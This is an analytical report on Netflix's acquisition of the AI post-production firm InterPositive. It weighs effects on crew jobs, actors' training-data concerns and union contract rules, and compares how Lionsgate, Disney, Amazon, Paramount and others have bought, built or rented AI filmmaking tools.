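Stout (2026) reports in *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* that the investment bank Jefferies estimated average viewing had fallen from 66 hours a month per member in the first half of 2023 to about 49. If that is right, Sarandos's plan to spend the savings on more content may not help much. Members who watch less each year may not be short of things to watch, and the money might do more good improving the programmes Netflix already makes.

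### Jobs

AI was a central issue in the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors against studios including Netflix. Some people who work with Netflix still reject AI. Guillermo del Toro, who made *Frankenstein* for the company, said while promoting the film in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI, according to Gerut.

Del Toro's objection seems to be mainly about art, and Sarandos has a reply to it. He told analysts in April that "it takes a great artist to make great art" and that AI would not change that. In July he said that "movies are being made by people who make movies". But neither remark addresses crew members' questions about how many people will work on those movies.

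The A.V. Club put the crew's objection bluntly, describing InterPositive's tools as doing work that a trained employee might do for "money and benefits". Affleck's own patent application supports the objection, forecasting large cuts in spending on visual effects and background actors.

Netflix's main answer is that AI makes shots that would otherwise not exist. If a production could never have afforded a full stadium, no extra lost a day's work when an artist generated the crowd. But if it could have afforded 300 extras and instead hired 50 and generated the rest, 250 people lost a day's work. Netflix has not said how often each happens. In the July letter, it wrote that "some" productions would have left out important shots without AI, while Sarandos said on the call the same day that this was true of "many of the cases".

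The answer is also hard to reconcile with the claim about cost. When Netflix says that AI did something for half the price of the usual method, it is comparing AI with a method that employs people. Netflix saved money only if the production would otherwise have paid those people, and in that case they lost work.

Sarandos's promise to reinvest the savings is a better reply, because total spending on content need not fall. The money may still go to different people. Netflix could use what it saves on an effects artist in Los Angeles to hire a drama crew in Seoul or license an existing programme.

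Affleck replied at the September conference that AI is "another form of computing" and continues a long series of technical improvements in film and television. The history of digital effects partly supports this view. Digital effects took work from model makers, but studios then hired large teams of digital artists. Generative AI may not repeat that pattern, since much of its appeal to studios is that it needs fewer people for the same shot.

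The nearly 1,000 jobs that Netflix cut in October are poor evidence either way. Ortutay and Chapman reported that the company attributed the cuts to wider "organizational changes". Netflix's workforce of about 16,000 also excludes most film crews, who usually work for one production at a time. The company could therefore cut office staff without affecting crews, or hire far fewer crew members without announcing any redundancies.

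### Training data

Actors and writers also worry that studios will train AI on their past work. Affleck answered in March that InterPositive's models focused on technique "rather than performances", but he did not address the open models they are built on or the actors who appear in each film's dailies. He also said the company had built in restraints to protect the filmmaker's intentions, but he did not describe them, and limits on what a tool may produce do not change what it was trained on.

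In April, Netflix's executives gave actors another reason to ask questions. Answering a question about AI in the creative process, Sarandos told analysts that the company had "significant and unique data assets". His co-chief executive, Greg Peters, said that unusual data on a large scale was critical in deciding where to invest in generative AI. They didn't say which data they meant. Viewing records would help Netflix recommend programmes but would be little use for generating a close-up, whereas footage from its productions would be very useful for that.

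Netflix's August 2025 guidance for production partners helps protect footage from outside software companies. Actors would need a separate promise about what Netflix itself may do with footage it owns.

### What audiences are told

Viewers who dislike AI complain that they can't tell where it is used. Netflix named three of the roughly 300 titles that used it in the July letter. It told investors that *The American Experiment* had 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage but did not identify the scenes.

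Affleck's comparison with a magician is the fullest reply so far, and it works reasonably well for a thriller. Audiences know that films use tricks, and no director stops the story to explain how the crew removed a wire. But the comparison only supports not telling people before or during the film, since a line in the closing credits would not spoil anything.

It works less well for a documentary, because the audience expects at least some of the pictures to be a record of what happened. Viewers are unlikely to mistake a moving picture of Washington's army for real footage, but they could easily mistake a generated crowd in a twentieth-century scene for archive film, and so treat an illustration as evidence.

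### Union contracts

Contracts with the Hollywood unions turn some of these objections into rules. Netflix negotiates them alongside the other large studios. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the Writers Guild of America first won detailed terms on generative AI in the agreements that ended the 2023 strikes. The writers' agreement ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June, so both covered productions with union members for most of the period in which Netflix counted its 300 titles. Both unions negotiated new contracts in 2026, which may have changed the terms described here.

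The actors' agreement of 2023 had four rules that matter for post-production.

| Subject | What the studio had to do | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replica of an actor | Describe the use, get consent and pay for the days the actor would have worked | A scene the actor never played |
| Digital alteration | Get consent, unless the result stayed substantially as scripted, performed or recorded | A changed expression |
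| Replicas of background actors | Get consent, and not use replicas to avoid hiring the required number of extras | An enlarged crowd |
| Synthetic performer | Notify the union and give it a chance to bargain | An invented character in a human role |

The rule on alteration exempted ordinary post-production, including changes for continuity, wardrobe and timing. Much of what InterPositive offers, such as correcting colour or removing stunt wires, would therefore not have needed the actors' permission.

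A missing close-up is harder to classify. If the software enlarges a look that an actress gave in a wide shot, the studio can argue that her performance is substantially as she gave it, but if she was looking down at a menu and the software generates a reaction, the studio would have needed her consent. An editor might move from the first case to the second by asking for one more version. The agreement also contained no general ban on training AI with actors' performances.

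Generated crowds were another weak point. The rule on background actors covered copies of real people, who can complain if a studio misuses their likeness. If a studio generates a crowd of invented faces instead, the extras it might otherwise have hired would have little way of knowing they had lost the work.

The writers' agreement had less effect on tools like InterPositive's, which make pictures rather than text. Under the agreement, AI could not be a writer, and studios could not make writers use it. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them included AI-generated text. The guild reserved the right to challenge the use of scripts as training data. These rules would matter more if Netflix used AI to write at the concept stage.

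Film crews have a separate contract, which their union, IATSE, agreed in 2024 and runs until 31 July 2027. It bars studios from requiring a member to write AI prompts if that would displace another worker it covers. Many visual effects artists have no union contract, although their work is among the most exposed to these tools. American agreements also give little protection to local crews in India and Brazil, where Netflix found two of its three examples.

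## What other studios did about AI

The other large Hollywood studios negotiate with the same unions as Netflix, but they took different approaches to AI. Lionsgate hired a start-up to train a model on its films. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued AI companies, and Disney later agreed to license its characters to an AI company. Amazon and Paramount developed their own AI tools.

### Lionsgate's custom model

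In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, agreed to let the start-up Runway train a video model on its films and series. Only Lionsgate and the filmmakers working with it could use the model, according to TV Technology's *Lionsgate Says It is Working with Runway Partners*. *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation* reported that Runway planned to fine-tune one of its existing models by training it further on Lionsgate's material. InterPositive probably adapts its base model to a single film in much the same way, so Lionsgate's experience is the nearest thing to an earlier trial of the idea.

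Lionsgate contributed a library of more than 20,000 titles, which gave Runway professional footage without a copyright dispute. Neither company published a price.

A year later, the results had fallen well short of the plan. TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate's Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* cited two people familiar with the arrangement, who said that a custom model trained on one studio's films could not produce the ambitious projects the companies had in mind. "The Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model," one person said, adding that Disney's was also too small.

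Lionsgate's library holds roughly 100,000 hours of footage if its average title runs for five hours, counting all the episodes of a series. YouTube has long said that people upload around 500 hours of video a minute, which adds up to that much in less than four hours. Runway had already trained its existing model on other footage, but adding Lionsgate's films could bring only a limited improvement in how the model depicted human movement and light.

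The law was also uncertain. A studio usually owns the copyright in its films, but the actors may have rights in their faces and voices, and older contracts were written without AI training in mind. Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had boasted that he could use AI to turn an action franchise into an anime for younger viewers: "Three hours later, I'll have the movie." Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor, told TheWrap that such a film might get only a "Swiss cheese copyright", because American law protects human work and a prompt may not involve enough of it. This is less of a risk for InterPositive, since a repaired shot belongs to a film that people wrote, acted in and photographed.

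Lionsgate answered that its AI work was going ahead as planned and that the contract did not tie it to Runway. In June 2026 the two companies extended their partnership. Runway (2026) announced that Lionsgate had taken a stake in it and that they would develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes based on Lionsgate's existing titles. The companies did not disclose the size of the stake. Particle.news' *Lionsgate Takes Stake in Runway to Co-Develop AI-Generated Content* (2026) described the stake as non-cash, so Lionsgate presumably paid with something else, such as rights to its titles. The article put Runway's value at about $5.3 billion, which would make each 1% worth about $53 million.

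In its June announcement, Runway described the 2024 partnership as using its tools for storyboards, previsualization and finished shots. It did not mention the custom model at the centre of the original deal. Lionsgate seems to have become a favoured customer and part-owner of Runway, using its general tools. That is a reasonable position for a mid-sized studio, but quite different from having its own model.

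### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, on 11 June 2025. The complaint accused Midjourney of "calculated and willful" infringement and showed its images of the studios' characters beside the originals, according to FBT Gibbons' *Midjourney Faces Disney Lawsuit Just as Court Backs Fair Use*. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in September, and the court has since combined the two cases. Also in September, all three studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes a video generator.

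The studios object both to the copying done to train Midjourney's models and to the pictures customers generate with them. Midjourney's defence to the training claim is fair use, the rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Concentrating on the pictures lets the studios show a judge a recognisable picture of Darth Vader without having to explain how a model learns. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* pointed out, however, that every picture is different, so the studios may have to argue about each one separately.

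In 2026 Midjourney and the studios fought over whether the studios had to hand over documents about their own use of generative AI. A magistrate judge mostly sided with the studios in June, requiring them to disclose their use of AI only where it led to images or videos for consumers (*Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, 2026). Midjourney asked for a review of that decision (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It argued that if studios were training models on other people's work for their own storyboards, that would show such training was normal in the industry. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition and said his clients did not want to stop AI or close Midjourney, according to *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026), a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

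Midjourney also wants the court to throw out part of the case. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, and in July Midjourney argued that the same reasoning protects a company whose users ask it to generate Batman. The studios replied in August that the ruling still allows claims against a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Even if Midjourney wins on this point, the studios can still pursue their claims about its own copying.

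That motion was still undecided in October. On 29 September, the magistrate judge had approved a procedure for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios have so far won access to evidence but no money. A settlement could be large, since Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a case about pirated books, but image and video training may raise different questions.

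Netflix is not a plaintiff, but the outcome matters to it. InterPositive built its system on open models that other developers had trained on footage InterPositive has not identified. If American courts decide that such training needs permission, Netflix may have to replace the base model. If they decide that it does not, AI companies can train on any Netflix series they obtain lawfully, though not on the dailies, which Netflix never releases.

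### Disney's licence to OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, six months after suing Midjourney, Disney announced a three-year licensing agreement with OpenAI. It would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded actors' faces and voices, which avoided the question of consent that had troubled Lionsgate.

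Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, give its employees ChatGPT and show a selection of the fan videos on Disney+. OpenAI would give Disney warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. Fortune (2025) reported that Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, spoke of a licensing fee, but Bloomberg later said that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash fee. Disney's return on the money and characters it contributed would therefore have depended heavily on OpenAI's share price.

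On the day of the announcement, Disney also sent Google a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission. Iger said talks with Google had failed to "bear fruit". Within six months, Disney had sued two AI companies, threatened a third and prepared to buy shares in a fourth. The lawsuits and licensing support each other, because a lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to pay for a licence, and a paid licence helps show a judge that there is a market for permission.

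Disney's agreement with OpenAI lasted less than four months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the companies were winding down the partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). OpenAI was simplifying its product range. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* reported that OpenAI closed the app and the interface that let other companies build on Sora, and that the Disney agreement was not yet final. Disney had probably not paid the $1 billion. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, thought the two sides might never have agreed on final terms anyway.

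Disney lost little by this except time. It kept its characters, and it said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End* (2026). The licence was for fans' videos, so no film crew lost its tools. A studio that had built its effects work around Sora would have been in much more trouble. OpenAI withdrew from the deal nineteen days after Netflix announced its purchase of InterPositive, and the withdrawal is a strong argument for owning the software.

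### Amazon's platform

Amazon had the engineers and computers to build its own AI tools. Reuters' *Amazon pioneers smarter filmmaking* (February 2026) reported that Albert Cheng, a veteran entertainment executive, was leading a group at Amazon MGM Studios to make film and television production cheaper and faster with AI. He called it a start-up within the company. The group was what Amazon calls a "two-pizza team", one small enough to feed with two pizzas, so it may not have been much larger than Affleck's.

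A few outside filmmakers began testing the tools in March. In May Amazon announced a fund for creators who use AI and ordered three animated series from it, including *Punky Duck* from the director Jorge R. Gutierrez. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*, the series will use Project Nara, a platform that Amazon reserves for its studio and the creators it selects. Teams can use it to generate and edit video and comment on each other's work. It also connects to programs artists already use, such as Blender and Adobe's.

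Nara uses other companies' video models alongside Amazon's own, which Amazon trained on its existing films and series, Blex Media reported. This is a sensible answer to the problem Lionsgate ran into, because Amazon can rely on outside models for the general knowledge of the visible world that its own titles don't provide. It can also add better outside models as they appear. The system has safeguards to stop outside models from absorbing Amazon's material, according to Particle.news' *Amazon MGM Studios Sets March Closed Beta for AI Production Tools*.

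Amazon's accounts do not separate the cost of Cheng's team, so outsiders cannot compare it with the $587 million Netflix paid for InterPositive. Amazon can also use Nara to promote AWS, its cloud business, which rents computing to the rest of the film industry. Netflix could not get this benefit from InterPositive. AWS executives have presented Nara as an example of what their customers could do.

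Amazon announced the three series without release dates, so viewers have had little chance to judge them. CreatorStack's *Amazon's AI Creator Fund* reported that one creator had already dropped out after protests from other artists. CreatorStack is a minor site, and the claim needs a better source. If it is true, Amazon has met the same resistance that Netflix hoped Affleck's name would reduce.

### David Ellison's plans for Paramount and Warner

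In July 2024, while his company Skydance was arranging to buy Paramount, David Ellison told investors that Paramount had to become a "tech hybrid" that did more production in the cloud and used generative AI to improve efficiency (Fortune, 2024). Skydance had already made part of *Spellbound*, an animated film distributed by Netflix, on a cloud system it was building with his father's company, Oracle, according to Screen Daily.

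In March 2026 Ellison described a more radical use of AI, which could let Paramount make several versions of a film and test them on audiences before choosing one. "If you can make the movie 15 times, 20 times," he said, the studio could learn what works and tell better stories. Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison's AI Plan*, expected every union and director to oppose this and thought the changes would start in the company's back office. The following month RightsTech's *Paramount Tests AI Tools in Development as Cost Pressures Mount* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Paramount was testing AI to evaluate scripts.

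Ellison made his March remarks at a finance conference alongside Gerry Cardinale, who sits on Paramount's board. Cardinale's firm, RedBird, had invested in Paramount and backed InterPositive, so he was well placed to suggest InterPositive to Paramount before Netflix bought it. It is not publicly known whether he did. Paramount may have had no interest in InterPositive, or may not have wanted to spend another $587 million while it was buying Warner.

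By November Ellison was running the combined company, now called Skydance. He told investors that the AI tools it had been developing were at an early stage, but that content would become easier to produce. He also said that AI was a tool for artists and would never replace them. *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026) reports his example of *The Terminator*, which he said cost $4 million in 1983 and would cost $60 million to $70 million to make today, shot for shot. Adjusted for inflation, $4 million is about $13 million now, so by his figures the same film would cost roughly five times as much in real terms. He hopes that cheaper effects will let studios take a chance on an unknown director again.

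Ted Sarandos makes a similar argument at Netflix, and it has the same weakness: a studio that saves money doesn't have to spend it on unknown directors. Skydance has less freedom than most studios because it carries about $80 billion of debt, and its lenders will want some of any savings. Ellison has not named a film that used the new tools or said what they cost to develop, so the results can't be judged yet.

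Skydance also inherited Warner's suit against Midjourney, so it is suing over AI while building its own AI tools. Similarly, Peacock, the streaming service owned by Universal's parent, introduced an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), while Universal was still in court.

### Lightstorm and A24

The closest parallel to Netflix's purchase came in September 2026, when Lightstorm Vision, one of James Cameron's companies, bought Outsyders, which uses AI in making 3D films. Chitwood (2026) reported in *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders* that Cameron wanted to handle the whole 3D process in one company. Like Netflix, Lightstorm wanted a company with a narrow specialty and had a famous director to promote the result, though Cameron was on the buyer's side.

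In June, Google invested $75 million in A24, the independent studio behind *Backrooms*. *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership* (Knapp, 2026) reports that this was Google's first stake in a film studio and came with a joint research programme to develop new tools and techniques for filmmakers. The investment was about an eighth of what Netflix spent on InterPositive. A24 gets money and access to a leading AI laboratory, but Google will presumably learn a good deal from A24's filmmakers and can sell its tools to anyone.

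### Buying, building or renting

A studio that wants AI tools can buy a company, build the tools itself or rent them from a supplier. Renting costs least at the start, and the supplier spreads the cost of development over many customers. A studio that owns its tools pays the full cost, so it needs ownership to provide something a rental contract can't.

Protecting unreleased footage is the most obvious possible reason to buy an AI supplier rather than hire one, though ownership isn't the only way to do it. A project-specific model has to learn from dailies, and a leak could spoil a film that cost $200 million. Netflix can give InterPositive's team that footage without sending it to another company, and ownership makes it easier to check what happens to the footage and to forbid anyone to reuse it. But studios have trusted outside effects houses with unfinished films for decades under strict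 contracts, and an AI supplier could sign similar ones. Netflix itself has long rented computing from AWS, a part of Amazon.

Avoiding dependence on a supplier is a stronger reason for a studio to own its AI tools. Disney's partner dropped its video generator within months, and a supplier can also raise its prices or change a model halfway through a production. If the model changes, new shots might no longer match finished ones. Netflix can keep an old version of InterPositive's software running until a film is done. It still depends on outside developers for the open models underneath, and they could stop releasing new ones, but Netflix can keep using the copies it has already downloaded if the licence allows it.

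However, outside models keep improving, and a studio that rents can switch to the best one each year. An owner therefore gains only the extra money its tools save each year compared with the best tools it could have rented. This lead may be large in the first year and then shrink as outside models catch up. The table shows how large the lead would have to be at the start for Netflix to recover $587 million. It assumes that Netflix could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere and that the savings arrive at the start of each year, and it ignores tax and running costs. The last column uses the rough estimate of $1.8 billion a year for post-production and effects on Netflix's own productions.

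| How fast the lead shrinks | Lead needed in the first year | Share of post-production spending |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $53 million | 3% |
| 20% a year | $160 million | 9% |
| 50% a year | $320 million | 18% |

If competitors halve InterPositive's lead every year, the purchase would pay off only if the tools initially saved Netflix almost a fifth of its post-production bill beyond what rented tools could save. That seems unlikely for a product that was unfinished when Netflix bought it. A lead that shrinks by a fifth each year is more plausible, and the purchase might then pay off. InterPositive's team can also slow the decline by improving the tools, and its ability to do so is a large part of what Netflix paid for.

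Exclusive use helps only if competitors can't get something similar. Lionsgate had the sole right to its custom model and gained little from it. Netflix and Amazon don't share their tools, so crews at other studios can't help them find faults. Exclusivity may help Netflix more by attracting directors than by saving money, because a director who likes the tools has to make the film at Netflix to use them.

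Buying a company also carries the risk that its staff will leave. InterPositive had about 16 employees when Netflix bought it, so Netflix would lose a quarter of the team if four resigned. It would keep the patents, footage and trained models, but the remaining staff might struggle to develop them. Building in-house carries the same risk, though Amazon has thousands of other AI engineers to draw on. Studios that rent AI tools face little of this risk. If Runway's best researchers leave, Lionsgate can use another supplier.

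Most of the studios mix these approaches. Amazon builds its platform and rents some of the models inside it. Netflix has Eyeline and its animation studio INKubator as well as InterPositive, and it can still rent a tool for a particular job if its executives are willing to admit that the tool is better than their own.

### The case for a small specialist

Lin Cherry, a media lawyer, was among the first to praise the purchase. In *What Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking company really shows* (Cherry, 2026), published the day after the announcement, she argued that studios now need better systems for making stories as well as for delivering them, and that Netflix was investing in the tools its creators use. She wrote before anyone had reported the price, and her argument supports owning production tools without establishing whether these were worth $587 million. Cherry did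 not think technology was enough, and put more weight on theme parks and other places where fans can meet.

FilmTake's *Netflix’s $600 Million AI Bet on the Future of Film Production* put post-production at 20% to 40% of the budget of an effects-heavy production and noted that much of this goes on revisions. A tool that gets a shot right in two attempts instead of six would save money on every such production. FilmTake thought that the advantage of more efficient production "compounds over time", which could happen if the team learns something from each film that improves the next. It offered no evidence that this had happened yet, and it acknowledged that InterPositive might prove to be a marginal tool.

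Other studios' experience since 2024 supports InterPositive's narrower approach. Lionsgate's model failed at making whole scenes and films, which InterPositive does not attempt. Jonathan Yunger, who runs the AI film company Arcana Labs, told TheWrap in September 2025 that the most effective uses of AI at the time were adjusting backgrounds and making custom models of specific sets. InterPositive's product does this kind of work, though Yunger was not talking about the company.

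A specialist can also benefit from other developers' progress. InterPositive's soundstage footage and shot-labelling system are not tied to any one model, so when someone releases a better open model, the team can train it on the same material and have better tools within weeks or months. On this view, Netflix bought a way to train future models in film craft. This approach works as long as open models stay reasonably close in quality to the best closed ones, which nobody can retrain without the developer's permission.

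### The case that general models will overtake it

An unnamed AI expert who knew how film productions used the technology took the opposite view. Discussing Lionsgate, the expert told TheWrap that a model needs "as much data as possible" to get muscles, physics and lighting right, and that any model built around one studio's library would have limits. The same reasoning applies to InterPositive, which has 16 people and eight months of its own footage, except that it gets most of its general knowledge from open models.

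General models improved a great deal after that interview. At the time, Google's Veo 3 made eight-second clips and had trouble matching lips to speech. Patton (2026) reports in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* that by August 2026 the AI company Higgsfield was giving away the prompts behind *Hell Grind*, a feature-length film made with AI. Characters in such a film have to stay recognisable from one shot to the next, the consistency that Netflix had called hard to get from other AI tools.

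Suppliers have also moved into repair. In July 2025 Runway introduced Aleph, a model that can relight existing footage, remove objects from it or show the scene from another angle. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, accepts pictures and video clips as references alongside a written prompt. A director could give such a model the wide shot of the diner and a few stills of the actress, and ask for the missing close-up without training anything on the film. By August Runway was selling unlimited use of the newer Seedance 2.5 alongside its own models. Runway is a leading developer, so its decision to resell a competitor's model suggests that the best model changes quickly and that customers can switch at little cost.

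If a few reference clips work as well as a project-specific model, InterPositive loses its main technical advantage. *Hell Grind* does not show whether they do. Every shot in a wholly generated film comes from the same kind of source, so small errors in skin or grain are consistent and viewers may accept them as a style. A generated close-up in a Fincher film has to match the camera shots before and after it, because the audience can compare them, and it has to look convincing on an IMAX screen. Training on hundreds of hours of dailies should help, because the footage shows the actress in many lights and from many angles, but a large enough general model may need only a few examples.

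Netflix could test fairly cheaply whether InterPositive's software is better than the best general models. It has the dailies of many finished series, including close-ups that the editors used. It could hide one of those close-ups, ask InterPositive's software and the general models to recreate it from the other footage, and have editors compare the results with the real shot without knowing which was which. Netflix would have to repeat the test every few months as new models came out. InterPositive is most likely to fall behind first in colour correction, wire removal and simple relighting, because other companies already sell tools for them and the work requires little knowledge of a particular film. It has the best chance of staying ahead in matching an actor's face in a shot that nobody filmed, which is also the use that actors have most reason to object to.
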